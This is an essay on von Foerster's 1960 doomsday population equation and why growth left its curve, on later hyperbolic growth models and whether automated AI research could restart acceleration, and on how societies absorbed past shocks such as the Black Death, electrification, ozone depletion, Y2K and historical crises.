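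Von Foerster and colleagues made the opposite assumption about people. People can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles one player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition should play better, so they let the growth rate rise with the population:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

The constants a₀ and k have to come from data. If k is 1, twice as many people grow at twice the rate, so the number added each year is four times as large. Putting this rate into the first equation and integrating gives

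N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date on which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. They called that date doomsday. They then collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, discarded any that seemed to copy one another, and looked for the constants that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the end date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. The data were not precise enough to identify a particular day, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

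The exponent is so close to 1 that dividing 179 billion by the number of years left gives nearly the same result as the full formula. In 1958 there were 69 years left, which gives 2.6 billion people, compared with 2.7 billion from the full formula.

The doubling time also follows from the formula. For N to double, the time left must shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.99), or about 2.01, so a doubling takes about half of whatever time remains. From 1958 the population would double in 35 years, again in 17, and again in less than nine. There is always time for one more doubling before the end. (A digitised copy of the article says that a doubling takes 0.445 of the time left, which doesn't follow from the formula and may be a misprint. The right figure is 0.503.)

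Von Foerster and his students claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten, because they were extending their data by only 4%. That figure is correct in years, but their curve doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958 and without limit in the remaining 69 years, so nearly all its growth lies in the period for which they had no data.

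They also ran the equation backwards for fun, and it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the then-estimated age of the universe.

### When population left the curve

The table sets the curve beside current United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | On the curve | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
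| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | infinite in November | 8.3 |

For about 35 years, the world had more people than the equation predicted. *Science* published follow-ups in 1975 and 1987, titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*). Population was still ahead in 1994, roughly halfway to the predicted doomsday, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. It fell behind soon afterwards.

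The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), credits the equation with predicting population more accurately than most demographers throughout the 1970s and 1980s. But its figure for 2000 was about 12% too high, while the United Nations' 1958 projection of about 6.3 billion was very close.

The growth rate departed from the equation long before the population totals did. In the equation, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the end date, so it should have climbed from 1.5% in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate was about 2% in the 1960s and fell to about 1.3% by 2000. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen places the peak in the early 1960s in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), while *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman,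 2020) dates it to 1968.

In the 1960s, the population grew faster than the equation predicted and rose above the forecast. Predicted growth overtook actual growth in the mid-1970s, but the predicted total took another twenty years to reach the actual total. Someone who looked only at the total in 1990 would have thought the forecast was on course, even though growth had stopped accelerating more than twenty years earlier.

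World population reached two billion in 1927, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022. These doublings took 47 and 48 years, but under the equation the second should have taken about half as long as the first.

People began having fewer children. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population boom came mainly from keeping children alive, through sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs, rather than from people having more of them. That source of growth runs out once few children die young, and parents who can expect their children to live usually choose smaller families.

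Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at a research institute near Vienna, makes a stronger objection in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. He argues that the biological limits of fertility would have stopped hyperbolic growth in any case. A rough calculation supports him. The highest national birth rates on record are a little above 5% of the population a year, and the curve required 5% growth by early 2007. After that, humanity could hardly have kept up with the curve even if nobody had ever died.

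It is also doubtful that the equation described two thousand years of history. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted it to modern population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found much slower growth until about 1700, then hyperbolic growth with an end date of 2030, then a slowdown after 2000. His curve for the earlier period gives about 190 million people at the time of Christ, twice as many as the 1960 equation gives. He attributes the switch around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the pattern von Foerster projected was three centuries old and had a particular cause.

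The date was also less certain than it looked. Yakovenko describes an earlier study of data up to 2000 that tried three arbitrary end dates, 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found an exponent fairly near 1 for each. The original article's margin of 5.5 years applied only if the formula was right.

Yakovenko's formula predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. The world seems to have passed that peak already, with about 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The UN expects about ten billion people by 2100. A new formula can describe the slowdown without explaining it, and it may fail in the same way as the old one.

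### A warning in the form of a joke

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he wanted an eye-catching way to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. His paper's subtitle contains an "if", and nothing has refuted that conditional claim. The title of another reply to his critics, in 1962, distinguished "projections" from "forecasts".

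But readers had some reason to take the article for a forecast, because it also states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and expresses considerable confidence that technology will keep up for at least three more generations.

He and his students joined an argument between optimists, who trusted technology to feed everyone, and pessimists, who expected famine. They agreed with the optimists about food but predicted that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" instead. By the equation, each person would have about two square metres of land on the day before its end date. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would keep births equal to deaths. That meant cutting the birth rate roughly in half, to just over two children per family.

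The article is vague about how to do it. It lists proposals already in circulation, such as legislation, heavy taxes on large families and space travel, though it notes that nobody could promise the travellers a re-entry permit. TIME presented the taxes as von Foerster's own recommendation.

MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, searched von Foerster's papers and found no sign that he favoured coercion. In November 1960, a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him that women without safe contraception or legal abortion had no real choice about family size. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly, and he kept both letters until he died. The papers also show that he wrote a withering answer to a letter in *Science*, then learned that its author, like him, had been joking, and had to rewrite the answer just before it went to press.

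In other letters, mathematicians and demographers called the article "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Spears says that specialists at the time already knew where the growth came from and had no reason to expect it to continue at that pace. Their argument was better because it concerned causes, and a closer fit to past data could not have answered it. But they could know why growth must slow without knowing when. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on an essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who says that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population in the 1960s and 1970s.

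Some people used the equation to support other causes. A chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason to use pesticides, and it came up in an American Supreme Court case on abortion in 1971. According to SciTechDaily, the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, the cut von Foerster had asked for, though this doesn't show whether such warnings help to prevent what they predict.

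When the date arrived, most of the coverage treated the forecast as a curiosity. Researchers in Vienna planned a "doomsday conference" for that day. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology site Ars Technica, calls the growth in the equation exponential, but exponential growth would not produce an end date.

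Birchenall drew a more useful lesson, that von Foerster had turned a temporary pattern into a universal law. He offered a parody in the other direction: if the whole world shrank at Japan's rate of 0.77% a year, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (At a steady 0.77% there would still be about two million people left on that date, so either he used another formula or the reports have lost a step.)

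According to UA.News, Ars Technica also compared the equation with religious and astrological predictions of the end of the world, none of which has come true. The comparison is a little unfair. The flood Dorothy Martin predicted had no mechanism behind it, while Ediev thinks the equation may have captured a real feedback, in which larger populations produce more knowledge, which improves survival and makes populations larger still. Economists have taken that possibility seriously for decades.

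### From counting people to counting output

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the feedback a theoretical basis. He assumed that most people live near subsistence, so the population is as large as technology can feed. He also assumed that everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, which others can copy freely. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, so technology improves at twice the rate, and the population therefore grows at twice the rate. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, but Kremer's explanation doesn't require humanity to act as one player.

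In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson looked at world output instead of population and described a different pattern, in which output grew through a series of exponential modes, each with a roughly constant doubling time. Output doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then about 70-fold. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every few weeks or months.

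He said that the record only weakly suggested such a jump, and his caution was justified because there had been only two past jumps. His account also allows steady growth to last for any length of time before the next jump, so steady growth today is no evidence either way.

Roodman returned to the hyperbola but added random shocks that could push growth up or down. He fitted his model, in which growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He then simulated 10,000 possible futures from 2019. In the median one, output became infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

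Roodman did not take this literally, and he stated that his simulations do not account for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. Neither the figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ nor the 1960 paper's margin of 5.5 years includes that uncertainty. He concluded that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and might collapse instead of exploding.

Roodman's fitted line has world output rising by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, but actual output rose by only a little over a fifth. The pandemic accounts for a small part of that gap. Roodman had already noticed that growth since 1990 was slower and steadier than his model implied.

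He also found that the model underestimated nineteenth-century output. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of his simulations. Growth up to 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly fast, even after he added the newer data. This pattern looks more like one of Hanson's jumps than a smooth curve.

In 2020 the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that figures for the distant past are too unreliable to show whether growth sped up gradually, and that the hyperbolic fit depends heavily on the last few centuries. A long period of slow, uneven growth followed by an industrial take-off could fit the data about as well.

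Roodman's own description of his data supports much of this. His first two figures are 5,000 years apart. He calculated the earliest by multiplying an estimated population of four million by an assumed $400 per person, and until 1800 his output series is mostly the population series converted into dollars. The scholars who compiled a standard set of ancient population figures acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

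Garfinkel's criticism weakens the claim that growth has accelerated smoothly for ten thousand years, but it doesn't challenge the accepted fact that growth is far faster now than it was before industrialization.

### The missing link, and what would restore it

If larger economies innovate faster, growth should have kept accelerating after 1960, but it did not. In 2019, the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that a cycle had ended. More people had produced more ideas, more ideas had raised output, and higher output had allowed the population to grow. The cycle ended when richer families chose to have fewer children, because extra output no longer produced extra inventors.

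Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives a similar account, but the 1960 date fits the world total better than it fits the countries where most of the inventing was happening. In the most advanced economies, output per person has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. The loop probably weakened there first, since families in many of those countries were already shrinking in the late nineteenth century.

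Steady growth still needs an explanation, because new ideas seem to get harder to find. In the models that *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* considers most plausible, the number of researchers must grow steadily just to keep the economic growth rate constant. Growth accelerates only if higher output makes the number of researchers grow faster. If this is right, the end of population growth should eventually slow economic growth.

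Alexander's explanation implies what could start the acceleration again, which makes it more informative than the view of one reader in a forum discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. That reader thought there was little to explain, because models of the early growth of anything naturally fit for a while and then stop fitting. This is a fair warning against extrapolation.

Machines that could do research would restore the link, because a rich society can build more computers without anyone having more children. It can also write more efficient software, so that the same computers run more automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to "population growth for AI labor". In that model, it would not be enough to make each automated researcher smarter without being able to run more of them, for the same reason that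 a fixed human population isn't enough.

This would produce acceleration only if each doubling of the software's efficiency took less than twice as much research as the one before. Suppose that 1,000 automated researchers run on a fixed stock of computers, and that a year of their work doubles the software's efficiency, so that the same computers can run 2,000. If each further doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and infinitely many fit into four years. If each instead takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third more than two years.

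The machines would also have to do nearly all of the work. If an essential step still needed a person, people would become the bottleneck, and faster progress elsewhere would mostly add to the work waiting for them.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome such obstacles, but describes the evidence so far as preliminary and sometimes mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves for future work whether its condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds once the wider economy is part of the loop. Even if the condition holds at first, it may not continue to hold, because computers need electricity and materials, just as von Foerster's growing population would have needed space.

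## How societies absorb shocks in small steps

World population stopped following von Foerster's curve without a global famine or a global plan. Some governments, above all China's, used force to lower births, but most couples who had fewer children did so for their own reasons, and together their choices slowed growth. People usually mean something like this when they say that humanity muddles through. Officials, factory owners, peasants and engineers have absorbed other shocks in much the same way, by adjusting a little at a time. Each kind of adjustment depends on conditions that an upheaval can remove.

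### How officials muddle through

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, asked readers to imagine an official who has to set a policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official would rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings. He would then list every possible policy, including the abolition of all markets and the abolition of all controls, work out the consequences of each, and choose the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this. He described what officials do instead:

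1. They start from the current policy and consider a few alternatives that differ from it slightly.
2. They compare the alternatives only where they differ, and ignore many possible consequences.
3. They don't settle their values in advance. An official finds out how much unemployment he would accept for lower inflation when he has to choose between two actual proposals.
4. They treat a policy as good if people with different aims can agree on it.
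5. They try it, watch what happens, and correct it in the next round.

A small step resembles something officials have already tried, so they can predict its effects from experience and undo it if it fails. They may still overlook something important, but Lindblom argued that every important interest has a watchdog, as *Assessing incrementalism* recounts. If the agriculture ministry forgets about rivers, anglers and water companies will complain, and officials will take the complaints into account in the next round of policy.

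Two years later, in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), Lindblom applied the argument to the American federal budget, which then totaled $70 billion and filled 2,000 pages. Committees can divide up the work, but someone still has to coordinate them, and each committee develops its own goals. Politicians also find it harder to agree on aims than on measures. If one wants a tax cut for its own sake and another wants it because it might create jobs, they can both vote for it without settling who is right.

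The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that this works only under three conditions. Present policies must be broadly satisfactory, and the problems and the means of dealing with them must both stay much the same from year to year. If the present policy is a disaster, a slightly different one probably will be too. Dror also worried that Lindblom had given officials a scholarly excuse for inertia.

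In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni added that small steps usually follow an earlier, large decision. American defence spending jumped from about 5% of national output to about 10% when the Korean War began, then stayed near that level for the rest of the decade. The yearly adjustments after the war were small and started from this higher level. Etzioni also thought that bargaining between organised interests neglects people who are not organised. He proposed "mixed scanning", in which officials survey the whole field roughly and study a few places closely, like a weather satellite with one wide-angle camera and one that zooms in.

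In 1979 Lindblom answered his critics by arguing that small steps needn't mean slow change, because a government can take many of them. A programme that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 24 years, which is more than a single increase of 50% once in a generation. He blamed slow change in the United States on the number of people who can veto a proposal, and they would presumably veto a large one more readily. He conceded that the watchdogs are weak on the biggest questions, such as the distribution of wealth, which politicians seldom debate.

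His reply addresses sluggish politics well but doesn't really deal with Dror's point about continuity. Correcting a policy takes time, and some problems grow too much in the meantime. In Britain in March 2020, coronavirus infections doubled about every three or four days. An official who changed one rule and waited two weeks to see the effect could have found sixteen times as many infections. The method works when officials can see the result of one step before the problem grows too large for the next step to handle.

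*Incrementalism*, a 2015 anniversary essay in the journal that published Lindblom's original article, finds that evidence for the limits of individual reasoning, and for the effect of conflicting preferences on policy, has grown stronger since 1959. It also finds that almost nobody now deliberately follows his full strategy, though its separate rules of thumb are thriving in many applied fields. Lindblom's explanation of why nobody can plan everything has therefore held up better than the alternative he recommended.

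### Electric motors in steam-age factories

A new technology can break settled routines as thoroughly as a war, but usually more slowly, because the old equipment still works. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). By 1899, electric light had reached 3% of American homes (David, 1990). In 1900, motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports. David remarked that an observer at the time could have seen dynamos everywhere, but no sign of them in the productivity statistics.

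| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Factory output per hour worked (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. When owners bought electric motors, they mostly used them at first to turn the same shafts. Later they gave each group of machines a motor and a short shaft, and eventually each machine its own motor.

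The last change mattered most. By Devine's estimate, energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so cheaper power alone couldn't have transformed a factory. But once wires had replaced shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Moving materials around accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wages, and the new layouts cut much of this work. They also suited light, single-storey buildings, which firms with sound four-storey mills didn't want to build.

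Figures for individual factories support this explanation of the delay. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that switched became more productive than those that didn't. Mills with water power, whose owners had already invested in dams and wheels, switched less readily than steam mills. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or single owners, presumably because they could raise money more easily. Mills near a hydroelectric plant also switched more readily, but only within about 30 kilometres.

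Such a delay can end when the new technology becomes cheaper to run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an existing steam plant costs 10 a year to run, while an electric plant costs 7 to run and 5 to finance, or 12 in all. The owner keeps his steam engine. A newcomer would have to finance either plant, so if steam would cost him 15 in all, he chooses electricity. If cheaper power then cuts the electric plant's running cost from 7 to 4, its total cost falls to 9, and all the owners of steam plants have a reason to scrap them at the same time.

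After 1914, regional utilities cut the real price of electricity, and the investment boom of the 1920s paid for new buildings. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth of 5% a year raises productivity by 63% in ten years, while 1% a year raises it by about 35% in thirty. People who argue that AI will spread slowly often cite the delay before this surge, but the delay ended in a decade of rather sudden growth.

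Economists disagree about how much of the surge electricity caused. Damron cites estimates of a quarter to a half. David and Wright also stress the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices, giving employers good reason to save labour. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, reject the idea that spillovers from electricity drove American productivity growth, and credit a system of innovation that let new methods displace old ones. But productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industrial groups in the 1920s, so the cause must have been something that many kinds of factory shared.

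### The Black Death

When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond by supplying more of it or using less. Engineers call this kind of response negative feedback because it counteracts a disturbance, as a thermostat does. The Black Death tested this process about as severely as anything in recorded history.

Plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and had crossed most of Europe by 1351. Estimates of the share of Europeans who died range from about 30% to 60%. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues put England's population at about 4.8 million in 1348 and 2.6 million in 1351, a fall of 46%. In 1349 John Clyn, a friar in Kilkenny, left blank parchment at the end of his chronicle in case anyone survived to continue it.

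The land and tools survived, so each remaining worker had more to work with. Suppose 100 peasants farm a district and half of them die. The survivors give up the poorest fields, and the harvest falls by only 30%. Each now produces 40% more (70 ÷ 50 = 1.4). A landlord with empty farms has to offer better terms or lose his tenants to a neighbour.

English employers and their allies in government tried to stop this. A royal ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 held wages to their level before the plague, and justices in Essex fined thousands of people in 1352 for breaking the rules. Cash wages rose anyway. But food prices rose too, and the purchasing power of a day's pay improved little until the 1370s. By the middle of the fifteenth century it had roughly doubled. (The gain in yearly income was probably smaller, because nobody knows how many days people worked.)

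Many English institutions survived the epidemic, including the monarchy, Parliament, the common law and the Church. Manor courts met during the epidemic to record which heir had taken over which dead tenant's land. Serfdom, however, almost disappeared, although no law abolished it. Rebels demanded abolition in 1381, and Richard II promised it but then broke his word. Lords short of tenants gradually accepted money rents in place of forced labour, and by about 1500 England had hardly any serfs left.

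So England muddled through in the sense that its government survived. But the end of serfdom was a transition, because it changed how most people lived, and it happened mostly in small steps. Someone who predicted in 1349 that lords and peasants would go on bargaining as usual would have been right, but wrong to infer that their relationship would stay much the same.

In Poland and Prussia, by contrast, lords tightened their hold on peasants over the following two centuries. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner argued from this contrast that scarcity of labour can't explain the end of serfdom by itself, because it also gives lords more reason to tie peasants down. Whether peasants gain depends on whether they can resist or leave. The comparison is imperfect, because fewer people may have died in Eastern Europe, and lords there also had a growing export market for grain.

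The economic historians Carlos Álvarez-Nogal and Leandro Prados de la Escosura concluded that the plague lowered income per person in Spain, where land was already plentiful, because it disrupted trade in a thinly settled country. The historian Stuart Borsch thinks Egypt fared even worse. Farming there needed thousands of people to maintain dykes and canals, and when too few remained, the irrigation failed and good land went out of use. Şevket Pamuk and Maya Shatzmiller dispute Borsch's account of wages, having found that urban workers' pay rose for a time.

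Mortality was also uneven. In 2022 a large team published a study of fossil pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 European countries. Farming shrank sharply after the Black Death in Scandinavia, France and central Italy, but continued or even expanded in Ireland, Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe. Pollen shows which crops and trees grew, so it is only indirect evidence of deaths. If the team is right, some places that seemed to absorb the plague well had lower death rates.

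Where feedback did restore some balance, it took a long time. The high wages of the fifteenth century came too late to help most people alive in 1349. Plague kept returning, and England did not regain its 1348 population until the early seventeenth century.

### Warnings that people act on

People can also respond to a shock before it happens. Huntington credited forecasts of American decline with helping to prevent it, but that claim is hard to check. The case of ozone depletion is easier to check, because scientists can measure both the danger and the response.

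In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction, and can then break down more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy something like 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

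The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, which nobody had predicted. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which originally required them to halve CFC production. They later strengthened it to a ban. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In a NASA simulation of a world that never restricted the gases, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

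Atmospheric measurements also provide evidence that the protocol worked, without relying on a simulation's model. In 2018 researchers found that concentrations of one banned gas, CFC-11, were falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. After the authorities there acted, emissions dropped again. If the rules made no difference, it would be hard to explain why emissions rose when people broke them and fell when people obeyed them.

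The date of the year-2000 computer fault was certain. Many programs stored years as two digits to save memory. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would get 34 in 1999 (99 − 65), but −65 in 2000 (00 − 65). Forecasters warned of failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

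Defenders of the Y2K repairs point out that engineers found the fault in important systems, and that some of the faults they missed did harm. In the last days of 1999, card machines in about 10,000 British shops stopped accepting payments because they checked dates a few days ahead, which fell in 2000. In 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them false results on the risk of Down's syndrome.

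The best evidence on the other side comes from countries and organizations that prepared little. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries such as Italy and Russia, which started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, had hardly more trouble. The same was true of the many small businesses and schools that made almost no preparations. If the repairs had prevented a catastrophe, those who didn't make them should have suffered one.

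That comparison is strong but imperfect, because countries that spent less also relied less on computers, used software that American companies had already corrected, and could learn which faults were serious by starting late. It still suggests that, for many systems, waiting for a failure and then fixing it would have been cheaper. Suppose 5 systems in 100 have a serious fault, and checking each system costs 1, or 100 in total. If a failure in an office costs 10, doing nothing costs 50, so checking is a waste. If a failure in a power grid costs 1,000, doing nothing costs 5,000, so checking is worthwhile. Organisations probably overspent on checking office systems, but were right to check power grids.

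A disaster that people prevented looks just like one that was never going to happen, so later observers tend to count successful warnings as false alarms and underestimate how often warnings are right. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, 10 of them about real dangers, and people act in time to prevent 6 of those disasters. Observers then see 4 disasters and 96 apparent false alarms. That record depends partly on people heeding warnings. If they had ignored all 100, there would have been 10 disasters, so a warning can be safely ignored 90% of the time, not 96%.

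The correction has limits, because 90 of the warnings in this example were still wrong. As with Huntington's waves of decline, a warning should count as a success only if there is evidence that it changed something, ideally from a comparison with a place where people did not act.

The ozone warning was also easier to act on than most, because a few dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs, they could develop substitutes, and instruments could detect cheating. A correct warning may achieve very little when millions of people would have to change their habits at their own expense for somebody else's benefit.

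### Why calm budgets jump

Government budgets mostly change a little each year, as expected if governments usually take small steps. But the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that long calm periods alternate with short bursts of large change. They called this punctuated equilibrium, a term the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould introduced in 1972 for species that stay the same for a long time and then change quickly.

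Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues collected yearly inflation-adjusted changes in each category of American federal spending since 1947. Many small independent influences usually add up to a bell curve, in which moderate changes are common and huge ones almost never occur. Compared with a bell curve, the budget data had far more tiny and huge changes and far fewer moderate ones. Researchers have since found the same pattern in the budgets of several other democracies.

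An invented budget gives an idea of the difference. In 95% of years it changes by a few per cent, following a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3 percentage points. In the other 5%, the spread is ten times as wide. Its overall standard deviation comes to about 7.3 points, so it can be compared with a plain bell curve of that width:

| Size of the yearly change | Plain bell curve | Invented budget |
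|---|---|---|
| Less than 3.7 points | 38% of years | 74% of years |
| Between 7.3 and 14.6 points | 27% of years | 2% of years |
| More than 29 points | 1 year in 16,000 | 1 year in 60 |

An analyst who looked only at the average spread would plan for moderate changes. Most years would bring less change than he expected, but one of the others would bring so much more that it ruined him.

Baumgartner and Jones think that resistance to change causes both the long periods of stability and the sudden shifts in policy. Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once, and any law has to get past committees, courts and lobbyists. While a subject gets little attention, the people who already manage it make small adjustments, much as Lindblom described. But as conditions change, the policy fits them less and less well. Eventually an accident, a scandal or an election draws attention to the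 mismatch, and politicians who had ignored the subject turn to it at the same time.

Suppose that the need for flood defences rises by 2 units a year. A government that responds at once adds 2 units every year. One that acts only when the shortfall reaches 10 adds nothing for four years and then 10 units in the fifth. If more vetoes raise the threshold to 20, the government adds nothing for nine years and then 20 units in the tenth. After ten years, all three have built the same amount, but more resistance has made the jumps rarer and larger. More people die if a flood comes in the ninth year, because the government with the most vetoes is then 18 units short.

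The shape of the data doesn't prove that this is what happens. The invented budget in the table has the same shape, even though its big years fall at random and nothing builds up in it. Wars and slumps are sudden, so even a government with no resistance to change would respond to them with sudden changes. Some jumps are also just accounting, since a small programme can double in size without anyone much noticing.

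Better evidence comes from comparing institutions. In 2003 Jones and two colleagues found that election results and other decisions that meet little resistance came closer to a bell curve than laws and budgets, which have to pass many obstacles. Vetoes can't fully explain the difference, though, because Baumgartner and others reported in 2017 that budgets in Brazil, Turkey, Malta and Russia were more erratic under authoritarian rule, when fewer people could block a decision. They suggested that authoritarian rulers hear less about problems as they develop, because they have less reason to listen and their citizens have less freedom to complain. If so, the anglers and water companies who complain to an agriculture ministry slow it down, but they also help it learn about the river's problems gradually.

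## When societies did not muddle through

A government that learns about its problems late has to make large changes quickly, and many governments have not survived the attempt. Histories of collapse tend to focus on a few famous cases, such as Rome. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin and a team of historians and anthropologists have tried to tally the outcomes of many more crises.

### How past crises ended

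The team's Crisis Database (CrisisDB) treats a crisis as a period in which signs of unrest or failing institutions increased compared with the previous fifty years or so. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) reports that the team consulted historians, searched the literature and collected 250 cases, of which 168 had enough evidence to analyse. They run from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century, and the median crisis lasted 22 years.

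Turchin gave early results in his book *End Times* (2023), and Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) repeats figures that match them:

| What happened | Share of crises |
|---|---|
| Revolution, civil war or both | 75% |
| Many of the elite lost their position | nearly two-thirds |
| The state ended, through conquest or break-up | 60% |
| The population fell | 50% |
| Someone assassinated the ruler | 40% |
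| Major epidemic | 30% |

In the later set of 168 cases, about half the crises included a civil war. FJehn also says that only about 5% ended in some kind of "collapse", which seems to contradict the finding that 60% of states came to an end. The two figures probably measure different things. The website of Seshat, the databank that hosts CrisisDB, lists "population collapse" as an outcome but has no general entry for the collapse of a state. If the 5% refers to population, the data give some support to the claim that people survive, but are strong evidence against the claim that institutions do.

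*Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) scored each crisis from 0 to 13 by adding up the bad outcomes that occurred. Only a few scored 0. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) found that the outcomes were uncorrelated, so knowing that a crisis brought an epidemic doesn't help predict whether it also brought a civil war. Crises also did not become milder over the centuries, though one would expect them to if societies had learned to handle them.

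These figures probably overstate how often trouble ends in disaster. An earlier version of the 2025 paper, *All crises are unhappy in their own way*, describes the cases as "suggested by historians", and historians are more likely to think of a troubled period if it ended in bloodshed. Suppose that 1,000 societies come under severe strain and 100 of them have a civil war. If historians remember 90 of those 100 but only 90 of the 900 that stayed peaceful, half the crises on their list will include a civil war, although the true share is one in ten. The database therefore records what happened in crises that people remember, and can't be used to estimate how likely the next bad decade is to become a crisis.

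Gaps in the evidence could instead make badly documented crises look milder than they were, if outcomes marked unknown add nothing to the score. *Data from: Navigating Polycrisis*, the published data file, lets coders mark an outcome as present, absent, inferred or unknown. In Seshat's *Crisis consequences*, for example, the entry for Cahokia, a large Native American settlement near present-day St Louis, records a population collapse but leaves it unknown whether there was an epidemic.

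Several of the same researchers retracted an earlier paper because of how it handled missing data. The paper, published in *Nature* in 2019, used Seshat to argue that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large. Critics showed that most of the entries on such gods were blank and that the analysis had treated the blanks as evidence of absence. The researchers retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a revised analysis with a similar conclusion.

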